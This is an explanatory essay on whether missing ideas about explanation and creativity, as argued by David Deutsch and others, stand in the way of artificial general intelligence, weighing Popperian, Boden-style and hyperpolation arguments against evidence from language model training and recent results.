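# Conceptual understanding as a bottleneck to artificial general intelligence, and what it means for timelines

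## What the claim says, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one, and much planning by governments and investors depends on when they succeed. A forecast of that date is called a timeline, and the useful ones give a probability for each year instead of a single year. Many timelines rest on quantities that people can measure and extrapolate, such as computing power and spending. Some thinkers, including the physicist David Deutsch, believe these are the wrong quantities to watch. They argue that AGI depends on new ideas, because nobody can yet say precisely what creativity, explanation and understanding are, and more computing power will not produce them until somebody can. This is the claim of a conceptual bottleneck. The usual reply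 is that machines can acquire abilities that nobody has defined, and have been doing so for years.

### AGI and its date

People mean different things by AGI, and the differences can move a forecast by decades. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as AI that performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also lists stricter definitions, including one that requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

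In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the forecasts depended heavily on wording. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap is reasonable, since automating all labour takes economic deployment as well as capability. Sarma and colleagues accordingly separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its spread into products and its effects on society. The conceptual bottleneck is a claim about first existence, because missing ideas might delay the invention of AGI but have little to do with how fast firms would adopt it.

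### How a language model is made

Most of the argument concerns language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers run a training procedure that adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, instead of writing rules for it to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this process and how the network's internal features emerge from it.

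Training begins with text, in enormous quantities. The procedure cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feeds the network a stretch of them, and scores it on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label anything, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each token serves as the label for the ones before it. In symbols, the procedure looks for weights $\theta$ that make

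$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible, where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token. The sum is small when the network gave high probability to the text that people really wrote. This stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The data stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff. For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives June 2026.

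The pretrained network continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Much of this is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its predictions supply the reward, and the model trains to score well without drifting too far from where it started. In another version, developers set problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a mathematics question with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model writes out its working and an answer. A right answer earns the reward, and training makes that sort of working more likely. Models trained this way produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Since early 2025, progress has come increasingly from this kind of training and from letting models compute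 for longer on each question, instead of from size alone. An agent is such a model with tools attached, such as a web browser and a memory.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a paper on why language models fail to generate scientific data beyond their training distribution, says that training on human preferences leaves the next-token mechanism unchanged. This is correct, since the model still emits one token at a time. But later training does change the standard of success. In pretraining, the right token is the one a person wrote, while on a checkable task it is any token that leads to a correct answer, including an answer no person has written. The common remark that these systems "only predict the next word" therefore accurately describes how they produce output, but not what they have learned to produce.

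Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters while keeping much the same method. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute". They attribute the algorithmic gains largely to many incremental changes, so these gains do come from ideas, but mostly small ones. Someone who believes in the conceptual bottleneck can accept all these figures and deny only that this trend leads to AGI.

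### Three claims that travel together

The conceptual bottleneck usually comes as a package, and it helps to unpack it:

1. Theory first: people must understand intelligence before they can build it.
2. Missing ability: present AI systems lack understanding or creativity.
3. Long timeline: therefore AGI is far off.

The theory-first claim is about builders' understanding, meaning what the people who make AI know about how intelligence works. The missing-ability claim is about machine understanding, meaning what a system can explain, transfer to new cases and discover. Any of the three claims could be true even if the other two were false.

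Nobody could have built an atomic bomb without the theory of nuclear physics, yet the first bomb exploded in July 1945, less than seven years after chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. AI might be in a similar position now. Perhaps the decisive idea was necessary and somebody has already had it, in which case present systems may already have the ability that matters and AGI may be close.

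Even if the missing-ability claim is true, the ability might arrive without any advance in theory. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. If training a network is similar, this year's models could lack creativity altogether and next year's could have it. Timelines could also be long even if no ideas are missing. Sarma and colleagues list shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the things that could bring on another "AI winter", and any of them might delay AGI for a long time even if models understood perfectly well.

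The argument is weakest at the word "therefore". If the theory-first and missing-ability claims are both true, somebody has to find an idea, but the claims don't imply that finding it will take long. That premise needs its own support.

The claims also differ in what would count as evidence. The theory-first claim is general, so a machine that acquires an ability nobody could define counts against it. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on examples, has produced such machines. It made large gains in recognising images and speech, tasks that had resisted hand-written rules. A defender can fairly answer that recognising a face is nothing like inventing an explanation, but this narrows the claim to one special ability. The best support for the narrower claim would be a long record of training that improves everything else and leaves that ability at zero.

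The missing-ability claim can be tested. Failures on problems unlike anything in the training data would support it, especially if they persisted from one generation of models to the next. A correct new explanation from a system that could not have copied it would be strong evidence against the claim. The relevant evidence for the long timeline is how quickly missing pieces have been found in the past and how many people and machines are now looking for them.

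### Prediction and explanation

Much of the dispute over machine understanding is about the difference between predicting that something will happen and explaining why it does. For example, a clerk with years of records from one harbour can predict next year's high tides from the regular cycles in the data, and sailors used tide tables for centuries before anyone could explain the tides. Newton's theory of gravity explains them. The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on its centre, and harder on the centre than on the far side. This stretches the oceans into two bulges, and as the Earth turns beneath them, most coasts get two high tides a day.

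The theory also covers cases that nobody has recorded. The difference in pull falls off with the cube of the Moon's distance, so a Moon at half the distance would raise tides with eight times the force. No harbour's table contains that answer. (The table can still be the better guide to the time of high water at a particular quay, because the shape of the coast matters so much. Explaining more is compatible with predicting worse.)

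Philosophers call the inventive step here abduction, which means coming up with a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. Deduction only draws out what the premises already contain, and generalising over more harbours would have given Newton only more tide tables. Some people suspect that training a language model on prediction can likewise produce only more tables. The training objective does not settle this, because a network that had to predict tides on thousands of planets, with moons of every size, would do best if something equivalent to the law of gravity formed inside it. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything like this happens in practice.

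### Kinds of creativity

"Creativity" causes as much confusion as "understanding", and the most widely used distinctions come from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she calls a person creative if they produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. She treats creativity as a matter of degree and identifies three forms of it.

Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploring happens inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought such as chess, the fugue or a branch of chemistry. She compares the explorer, who finds something the rules already allowed, to a driver who leaves the motorway for a small road that was always on the map. Transforming changes the conceptual space itself, so that someone can think what was previously unthinkable.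 *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes Move 37 by AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, as exploration, because the move was startling but within the ordinary rules of Go. It classes the shift to a Sun-centred astronomy, non-Euclidean geometry and Einstein's relativity as transformations. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) puts the same contrast in computational terms. Exploratory reasoning changes the candidate solution, while transformational reasoning changes the rules that decide which solutions are admissible.

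The distinction between exploring and transforming is not quite sharp enough to support the claim that AI can combine and explore but never transform. The AI researcher Alan Bundy used rugby to show why in a comment on the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), another version of Boden's essay. A team that finds a new tactic explores the game, and the board that amends the rules transforms it. Yet the board is also exploring a higher space of possible rules, with safety and spectacle as its constraints. Bundy did think a difference remained, because in the programs of the time a human had usually built the higher space, which was the hard part. Anyone who says that language models only explore therefore needs to say which space confines them and who built it. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) goes further and argues that Boden's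 scheme, made with a human creator in mind, now mostly serves to classify AI as "sophisticated search" and so as "not really creative". That seems too harsh on the scheme, which is clear enough to test claims against, but it is a fair warning about how people use it.

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to the world. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve has been creative in the personal sense, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. The personal sense is hard to test in language models because their training data may well contain the idea. To get around this, researchers can look for results that are new to the world, or they can train a model on data that ends before a discovery and see whether the model makes it.

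One of Boden's examples bears on the theory-first claim. Some art programs of her day altered their own rules at random and bred from the best results. Producing transformations was easy, she wrote, but stating human aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to choose among the results was hard, so a person chose. Training on human preferences got past this obstacle even though nobody had worked out how to state those values. The second network learns from comparisons which answers people like, and serves as an imperfect stand-in for taste.

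Machine understanding here means what a system can explain, transfer and discover, which outsiders can test. Consciousness concerns whether the system experiences anything, and the three claims don't depend on whether it does. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) likewise set aside whether computers could "really" be creative because it is a philosophical question with no clear answer.

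### AI in December 2026

Claims about what AI cannot do quickly become outdated. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed, among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, independent projects lasting several days and problems in mathematics and science that need novel insight. Neither limit still holds. The results that Genewein and colleagues collect include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, reports that its newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in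 30 hours. Progress is less striking in AI research itself, which matters a good deal if AGI needs new ideas about AI. In September Anthropic judged the preceding model "well below" its own researchers and engineers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical and technical arguments are meant to establish the strongest conclusion, that a certain method cannot produce a certain ability even in principle. This makes them fragile, because a single machine that gained the ability by that method would refute them. The history of AI offers real cases of ideas and engineering at work, but there are few of them, and it is easy to pick the one that supports your view.

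Experiments come closest to isolating the ability in question. If a model trained only on text from before a discovery makes that discovery, and nothing later leaked into the data, it cannot have recalled the answer. Failure is harder to interpret, because a small model or thin data could cause it as well as a missing idea could. Tests built from unfamiliar puzzles also guard against recall, but only while the puzzles stay unfamiliar. That may not be long, since Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. If a model makes a discovery that is new to the world, it cannot have copied the whole answer, because nobody had written it down. It remains unclear in such cases how much of the work people did and how many failed attempts went unreported.

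Surveys and forecasts are the only evidence that includes dates, but they offer little reasoning to support those dates. Changing the wording of a question can shift the answers by decades, and no respondent has a track record of predicting AGI, even those who know the technology well.

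## The argument that a theory of explanation must come first

The best-known defence of the theory-first claim comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. He made it in an essay for the online magazine Aeon, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished in abridged form. Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible. He thinks the people trying to build it have been working on the wrong problem. In steps, his argument goes like this:

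1. A general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object, including a brain, so a program for AGI must exist.
2. What sets people apart from apes and from existing software is the ability to create new explanations.
3. People create explanations by guessing them and then criticising the guesses. They don't derive them from data.
4. No list of correct outputs, and no test of behaviour, can specify this ability.
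5. So programmers need a theory of the ability before they can write the program. That theory is a matter for philosophy, and in sixty years the field had made no progress towards it.

### The steps in detail

Universality is the least controversial part of the argument. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, and ordinary laptops are universal except for their limited memory. Deutsch's work in the 1980s connected this to physics: given enough time and memory, some program can reproduce anything the laws of physics allow an object to do, to any desired precision. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a reply to the essay, argues more simply that if a brain can think, it is natural to suppose that a machine could too.

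Knowing that a program exists doesn't tell anyone what is in it. Deutsch stressed this to the psychologist Steven Pinker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker. A universal machine can run a program for speaking any language, he said, but it comes with no languages built in. Once computers are large enough, the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program.

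The claim about guessing comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He held that scientists start with a problem, guess at a solution and then look for what is wrong with it, rather than extracting theories from observations. On this view, data can refute a guess but never supply one. Deutsch uses the calendar as an example. Until 2000, every year he had seen began with "19", but he wasn't surprised when that changed, because he had an explanation of how calendars work and could use it to predict when the pattern would break.

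Criticism needs a standard, since many bad explanations fit the facts. Deutsch's standard is that a good explanation is hard to vary. Suppose someone says that the tides come from a sea god who breathes twice a day. You could replace the god with a giant whale and the explanation would predict the same tides. But if you change how gravity weakens with distance in Newton's account, it predicts the wrong tides.

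Deutsch's less familiar claim is that you can't specify a program that creates explanations by listing its correct outputs. You can specify a temperature converter this way, by stating which Fahrenheit figure should come out for each Celsius figure. But to specify a program that explains dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, you would have to list the acceptable explanations, and then you would already have done the work you wanted from the program. Deutsch thinks that evolving programs to pass a conversation test doesn't help either, because the judge would need the ability that the programs lack.

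Deutsch therefore concluded that AGI is a problem of philosophy, "not computer science or neurophysiology". As evidence, he wrote in 2012 that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been in 1950.

Despite this argument, the 2012 essay doesn't predict a very long timeline. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so Deutsch reasoned that the information responsible must lie in the small set of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concluded that the answer "cannot be all that difficult" and that a single idea may be all that is missing, although it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. This is a poor estimate of the difficulty. A small change might turn an ape's brain into a human one because the ape's brain already has most of the necessary abilities, including seeing, remembering and moving about. A programmer starting from nothing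 would have to build those too.

### What Deutsch has said since

In 2019, Deutsch turned the argument into advice for engineers in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a chapter of the collection *Possible Minds*. An AGI has no "fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output, he wrote, so its makers will have to give up the technique of defining an objective and training a program to meet it. Every language model is made with that technique. Deutsch also thinks an AGI would be a person, and he objects to training by reward and punishment on moral grounds.

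The chapter also claims that all the effort that had improved AI up to then had gone into narrowing what the programs could consider. His example was chess engines, which got better by considering only the branches likely to win. The claim fits chess engines well enough, but not language models, which replaced many specialised systems because one network could handle translation, coding and mathematics, including tasks that nobody had in mind when they trained it.

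Deutsch likes language models as tools. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he says that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and are "going in a great direction", but that the direction of AGI is "almost the opposite". In his view, a brain, a chess engine and a language model are equivalent as hardware and differ only in their programs, and AGI is the one kind of program that nobody understands "even in principle". When the interviewers asked what a sign of progress would look like, he said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why people had been wrong about it, rather than anything in a machine.

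The core of Deutsch's view hasn't changed, but two things have. One is how hard he expects AGI to be. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of a Cambridge talk from around 2020, reports him calling AGI inevitable "but very hard", with no sign that it is imminent. That is more pessimistic than the essay's talk of a single idea. In the Sana interview he doesn't estimate the difficulty at all. He wishes for some theoretical progress so that he could begin to say whether the rest will be fast or slow. The most prominent advocate of putting theory first therefore has no timeline.

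The other difference concerns evidence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch held a public discussion with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman proposed a test in which a hypothetical future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity (the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravitation) and can explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence, though he maintains that nobody can test for AGI as they would test software.

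He had already written in 2019 that we will know an AGI when we see one, so this isn't quite a reversal. But it does mean he accepts that the theory-first claim could be refuted. If OpenAI reached GPT-8 by more training and the model passed, AGI would exist without the philosophical theory. The test is demanding because Deutsch gives the most weight to choosing the problem, and people had already posed the open black-hole problems that Anthropic's model solved in 2026.

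### Percepts, concepts and unreachable errors

The mathematician Sarah Constantin reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by a different argument. She argued that deep learning had learned percepts but not concepts, and that learning concepts would take new ideas. A percept is a grouping of sensations, such as the look of a chair from any angle and in any light. A concept is something you can reason with. Someone who has the concept of a chair knows that a tree stump can serve as one, and that a chair made of wet paper can't, whatever it looks like. Her argument was a fair description of the image classifiers of 2017. It is much harder to apply to language models, which routinely answer questions like the one about wet paper, so anyone who still makes the argument has to say that the models handle the words without having the concept. Constantin's claim is at least easy to test, because it concerns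 what a system can do rather than what its builders know.

Thomas (2025) gives the most technical version of the argument in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*. Building on Popper and Deutsch, Thomas argues that AGI is limited by theory, not by data or scale. Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and competence as the ability to use such knowledge. By these definitions, many current AI systems are highly competent but not very intelligent.

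The main technical point is that training cannot take a model outside a fixed space of hypotheses. A language model has an architecture, a vocabulary of tokens and a maximum input length. Together these fix the family of probability distributions the model could ever represent:

$$F=\{\,p_\theta \mid \theta\in\Theta\,\}$$

Here $\theta$ is again the weights, and $\Theta$ contains every setting of them that the architecture allows. Training, including reinforcement learning, moves the model within the family. Thinking for longer only changes how the model draws answers from the distribution it has.

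Thomas then asks three questions that any theory of general intelligence should answer. A hypothetical system that learns from hospital records helps explain them. It finds that patients who receive a certain drug die more often, but this is because doctors give the drug to the sickest patients.

- **How do errors change as the system acts and learns?** Some errors are explicit: the system advises against the drug and a patient dies. Behind them are implicit errors, here the confusion of correlation with cause, which can go on producing new failures in new places.
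- **Which errors are out of reach?** If the system can only represent correlations, then no quantity of records will expose the mistake, because it has no way of stating the alternative.
- **How does the system create hypotheses that bring those errors within reach?** Somebody, or something, has to think of adding severity of illness to the model, or of asking what would happen if doctors gave out the drug at random.

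A theorem underlies the second question. $P(Y \mid X)$ is how often patients recover among those who happened to get the drug, and $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ is how often they would recover if someone intervened and gave it to them. Different causal models can predict exactly the same observations but different results from the intervention, so a system can't, in general, determine which model is true from observation alone.

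The theorem is correct, but it is a weaker argument against language models than it seems, because it applies to a learner that has observations and no causal assumptions. Human text also contains reports of randomised trials, accounts of what happened when people changed something, and plain statements about what causes what. An agent that can run code or laboratory equipment can also run its own experiments.

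The argument from a fixed hypothesis space has a similar weakness, as Deutsch's first step shows. A universal computer is also a fixed machine, yet it can run every program. Thomas allows that external memory would enlarge the space, and today's agents have memory and write and run their own programs. Their weights stay the same while they work, so they may not retain what they find out, but that is a problem with continual learning (learning during use), not a limit on what they can conceive.

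Thomas also argues that when language models seem to create knowledge in conversation, as they often do, the human partner is creating it. People steer the model towards the interesting question, notice when an answer is wrong and supply the missing fact. Afterwards they keep the conversations that went well and forget the others. This must be true of many impressive transcripts. If Thomas is right, the apparent creativity should fade as people withdraw from the work, and records of agents working alone can confirm or refute this.

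### Philosophy or engineering?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, answered Deutsch in 2012. He agreed that AGI was possible but denied that neglect of Popper's philosophy was holding it up. He attributed the slow progress to weak computers, scarce funding and the difficulty of combining separate components (for memory, perception, reasoning and so on) so that they helped one another.

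At the very least, this shows that sixty years of failure had more than one possible explanation. If the necessary computers didn't exist, the field would have failed with or without a good theory. Later events support Goertzel's view on hardware and money, since capabilities grew along with both. There is less support for his view on the difficulty of combining components, because the gains came mostly from training single large networks and not from the kind of integrated design he favoured.

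Another common objection, especially among programmers, is that the remaining work is to engineer search and learning. On this view, a program could generate hypotheses, work out what each implies, and discard the ones that clash with the data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of this, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple programs count for most. If Deutsch is right about universality, this hypothesis space leaves nothing out. But searching it would take far too much computation, because programs just 300 bits long, which is less than forty characters of text, already outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

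Calling creativity a search is therefore true but not very helpful, like calling sculpture a search through arrangements of marble. It does shift the dispute to the search's objective. Deutsch accepts that the quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas too large to exhaust, but he denies that the objective is fixed. People change their minds about what they are looking for as they go.

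Deutsch put the best argument for this to Pinker in the Walker dialogue. In 1900 nobody who wanted abundant electricity would have guessed that it could come from uranium atoms. A machine built then that was unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. Since nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will need, a creative system must be able to consider any idea. Pinker replied that this is a reason to leave knowledge unconstrained, and asked why goals should be unconstrained too. Deutsch answered that an inventor has to choose between steam, batteries and sunlight, and that choosing requires values that can change.

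Pinker's argument is stronger here. An engineer with a fixed brief adopts and drops dozens of intermediate goals without abandoning the brief. Deutsch has shown that the intermediate goals must be open to revision, but not that the final goal must be, and training requires only a final goal.

What about the claim that theories don't come from data? Thomas supports it with a result due to Popper and David Miller. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

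$$P(H\mid E)-P(H)=\frac{P(H\wedge E)\,P(\neg E)}{P(E)}-P(H\wedge\neg E).$$

Thomas reads the fraction as support for the part of $H$ that $E$ has already settled, and the subtracted term as a loss of support for the rest of $H$. If that is right, evidence never supports any claim that goes beyond the evidence itself.

Two coin tosses show what is wrong with this reading. Let $H$ be "both tosses land heads" and $E$ be "the first toss lands heads". With a fair coin, $E$ raises the probability of $H$ from 1/4 to 1/2 and indeed gives no information about the second toss. If the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at first, $E$ raises the probability of $H$ from 1/3 to 2/3, and under the formula the whole gain again comes from what $E$ has settled. But $E$ has also raised the probability that the second, still unobserved toss lands heads, from 1/2 to 2/3.

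The two cases differ because one assumes that a single unknown bias governs both tosses. Data and assumptions together can support conclusions about things nobody has observed. Deutsch would say that the assumption is the creative part, and that updating probabilities only lets us choose among guesses somebody has already made. That is reasonable for a statistician with a short list of hypotheses, but less clearly true of a large neural network, where nobody wrote the list and training can assemble structures its designers never thought of.

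### Programs that nobody wrote

Most of the argument can still hold in some form despite these replies. But its conclusion depends on the premise that because nobody can specify the ability to explain, nobody can build it without understanding it first. If that premise is false, AGI might arrive without a theory of explanation even if the rest of the argument is true.

The one known case of general intelligence arose without a prior theory of explanation. Evolution produced people through genetic variation and natural selection.

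Deutschians have a good answer to this. Evolution's search took billions of years and more organisms than anyone could simulate, and as far as we know it produced explainers in only one small branch of the tree of life. So evolution shows that a search without a theory can succeed, but not that people could carry one out. However, Deutsch doesn't make this reply when he considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs. He objects that success would involve vast suffering, and that nobody knows how to stop the result from getting stuck in a static culture. These are reasons not to try it, but they leave open whether it would work.

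Training is also much more efficient than evolution. Evolution tries changes at random, whereas a training procedure calculates which direction to change each weight in the network to reduce the error. Training also starts from the written record of what people have already worked out, which evolution lacked. In this way, training can find a program that nobody could write. For example, language models can tell a sarcastic sentence from a sincere one, although no programmer can list the rules for doing so.

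The Deutschian answer is that something can imitate the outputs of an ability without having the ability, as a parrot can say "E equals m c squared" without understanding it. Deutsch makes a similar point about apes, which can copy simple actions without knowing what the actions are for. A network trained on people's written explanations might likewise produce text that looks like explanation, but fail as soon as it needed an explanation that nobody had written.

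That could be right, but it fits awkwardly with Deutsch's own account of where human creativity came from. He argues that it evolved for copying rather than innovation, since people hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. He says outright that nobody can imitate novel complex behaviour without understanding its parts. A child watching an adult make fire, for example, has to guess what each movement is for in order to reproduce it. In his account, pressure to imitate complicated behaviour therefore produced brains that could guess explanations.

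If pressure to copy turned apes into explainers, it is hard to see why pressure to predict human writing couldn't do something similar to a network. A Deutschian can point to the difference in how much data people and networks use. Deutsch agrees in the Sana interview that someone who grasps the explanation needs only a few examples. A language model reads more than a person could in thousands of lifetimes, which may be enough for it to get by on shallow patterns. Looking inside the networks hasn't settled the matter. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that it remains hard to say how AI's procedures compare with known patterns of scientific inference, because people still struggle to understand the technology.

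Deutsch's remaining defence is that recognising success doesn't help anyone produce it. Training needs a score that goes up as the system gets closer to success, and he doubts that any such score exists for thinking. A program that fools a judge for ten minutes is not necessarily closer to being a person than one that lasts five. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to reward good explanations directly. A score for accurate prediction could favour the tide table over the theory of gravity, and Deutsch says we don't know how to build a judge that could reliably tell them apart.

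But evolution had no score for explanations either. The ability to explain spread because it helped our ancestors leave surviving offspring. A training objective doesn't have to measure explanation either, as long as explaining is a good way to do well on it and no simpler trick works just as well. Whether that is true of predicting text, proving theorems or getting a program to pass its tests depends on the task and the network, and a definition of creativity won't settle it.

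## Arguments that present methods cannot produce new ideas

Deutsch's argument is about what programmers must know before they can write an AGI. Other critics argue that systems trained with present methods can only rearrange what people already know, however large the systems become. Most of these critics name the part they think is missing, so their claims are easier to check than Deutsch's.

### Einstein's jump

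Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can handle two kinds of inference but lack a third, and that new theories begin with the third. Zahavy is a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, a system for proving olympiad problems. He takes the three kinds from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described each in terms of a rule, a case and a result. For example, the rule could be that rain makes the street wet, the case that it rained last night, and the result that the street is wet this morning.

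- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Zahavy compares it to running a program on an input to see what comes out.
- Induction goes from cases and results to the rule. After enough rainy nights and wet mornings, you conclude that rain wets streets. This is like writing a program to fit a set of known inputs and outputs.
- Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. You see a wet street and infer that it rained. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result.

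Only deduction guarantees the truth of its conclusion. (A street-cleaning lorry may have passed.)

Einstein drew a diagram of scientific discovery in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In it, a line runs from sense experience (E) to a set of axioms (A). The scientist then deduces particular statements from the axioms and compares them with experience. The step from experience to axioms is a jump rather than a logical deduction, and Zahavy identifies it with abduction.

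The test case is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein developed between 1907 and 1915. Zahavy argues that induction can't explain the discovery because hardly any data at the time contradicted Newton's theory. The one known failure was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. The bending of starlight by the Sun wasn't measured until 1919. This is a problem for the view that discovery is data compression, a search for the shortest program that reproduces the observations. Newton's errors were already close to zero, so nothing would have pushed a system that learned by reducing prediction errors to replace his concepts of space and time. If it had tried to correct its error on Mercury's orbit, it might well have added an unseen planet, as astronomers did.

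Deduction can't supply axioms either, since it starts from them. But Zahavy concedes that a present-day model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even have saved Einstein two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

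Zahavy argues that a language model couldn't have thought of the assumptions behind general relativity. Einstein got the most important one by imagining what a body feels. Someone falling off a roof feels no weight. Someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor and sees dropped objects hit the floor together, just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, an idea called the equivalence principle. Language models have words about falling but no sensations to attach them to, so Zahavy proposes giving AI simulated worlds to act in. He doesn't think a video generator is enough, since it shows apples falling only because that is what usually comes next in its training videos. He thinks the system has to be able to intervene, for instance by cutting the lift's cable, and see what happens.

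This is a good account of how Einstein worked, but a weak basis for calling language models "structurally incapable" of abduction. Zahavy's definition covers both diagnosis and the invention of new rules. Inferring rain from a wet street and a familiar rule is diagnosis, and language models do the same when they trace a fault in a program to its cause. Only their ability to invent new rules is in doubt. But Zahavy says the puzzles in ARC, a test where the solver has to guess a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap, so by his own standard a model that solves them has made a small one.

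The data were also less sparse than he suggests. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that a body's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it to within one part in a billion. This match is a coincidence in Newton's theory, but Einstein's principle explains it. Zahavy himself quotes Einstein saying that the thought gave "deep physical meaning" to this peculiar law. A learner that favored shorter theories as well as smaller errors would have had a reason to remove the coincidence. Zahavy answers that the simplicity appeared only at the end, after years of theories messier than Newton's. That shows the search was hard, but it doesn't rule out a machine carrying it out.

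A simulated world also doesn't fully address the problem Zahavy identifies. In Einstein's diagram, it would give the system more experience, but the system would still have to get from experience to axioms, which is the step Zahavy calls the critical bottleneck. The lift argument doesn't require much experience, since most people learn it from a paragraph of text and its ingredients were in print long before 1907.

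### Leaving the line

The philosopher Toby Ord has given the jump a geometric form. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, adds a third member to a familiar pair. Suppose you walk along a straight road with a device that displays a number, and note the reading at each kilometre post:

| Distance along the road (km) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 3.16 |

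Estimating the reading at 1.5 km is interpolation, because the new point lies between old ones. Estimating it at 4 km is extrapolation. Estimating it in a field beside the road is what Ord calls hyperpolation, since all the data lie on one line and the field isn't on it. The general definition uses weighted sums of the data points,

$$x=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

You are interpolating if you can reach the new point with weights between 0 and 1, extrapolating if you need some weights outside that range, and hyperpolating if no weights will reach it.

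The readings fit the formula $\sqrt{x^2+1}$, in which the 1 looks arbitrary. It makes sense if the device measures the distance to a beacon one kilometre from the road. The full formula is then $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, where $y$ is the distance from the beacon measured across the road, and the road is the line $y=1$. You can predict that the reading in the field at $x=3$, $y=4$ will be 5, although you have never left the road and don't know which side of it the beacon is on. Ord's own example uses the same formula for the edge of the curved patch of light that a lamp throws on a wall, which is a slice through a cone. In both cases the whole is simpler than the slice, which makes the guess reasonable. Ord suggests that hyperpolation could serve as a mathematical model of abduction.

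He also argues that generative AI is bad at it, and that this limits its creativity. One piece of evidence he found suggestive was that such models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. That was a fair point in 2024 but isn't now. The 2026 essay *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?* still presents this weakness as the best explanation of why AI struggles with creativity.

Ord himself describes an exception. Some models turn a single photograph into a short film, which adds a new dimension, time. They learned this kind of hyperpolation from a great many films, each of which shows a still image and what came next. The written record of science also contains examples of hyperpolation, so a language model might learn to do the same with theories. But there are far fewer of these examples, and they resemble one another much less than films do. The road is also an easy case because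 anyone standing on it can see the fields, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself that a dimension was missing.

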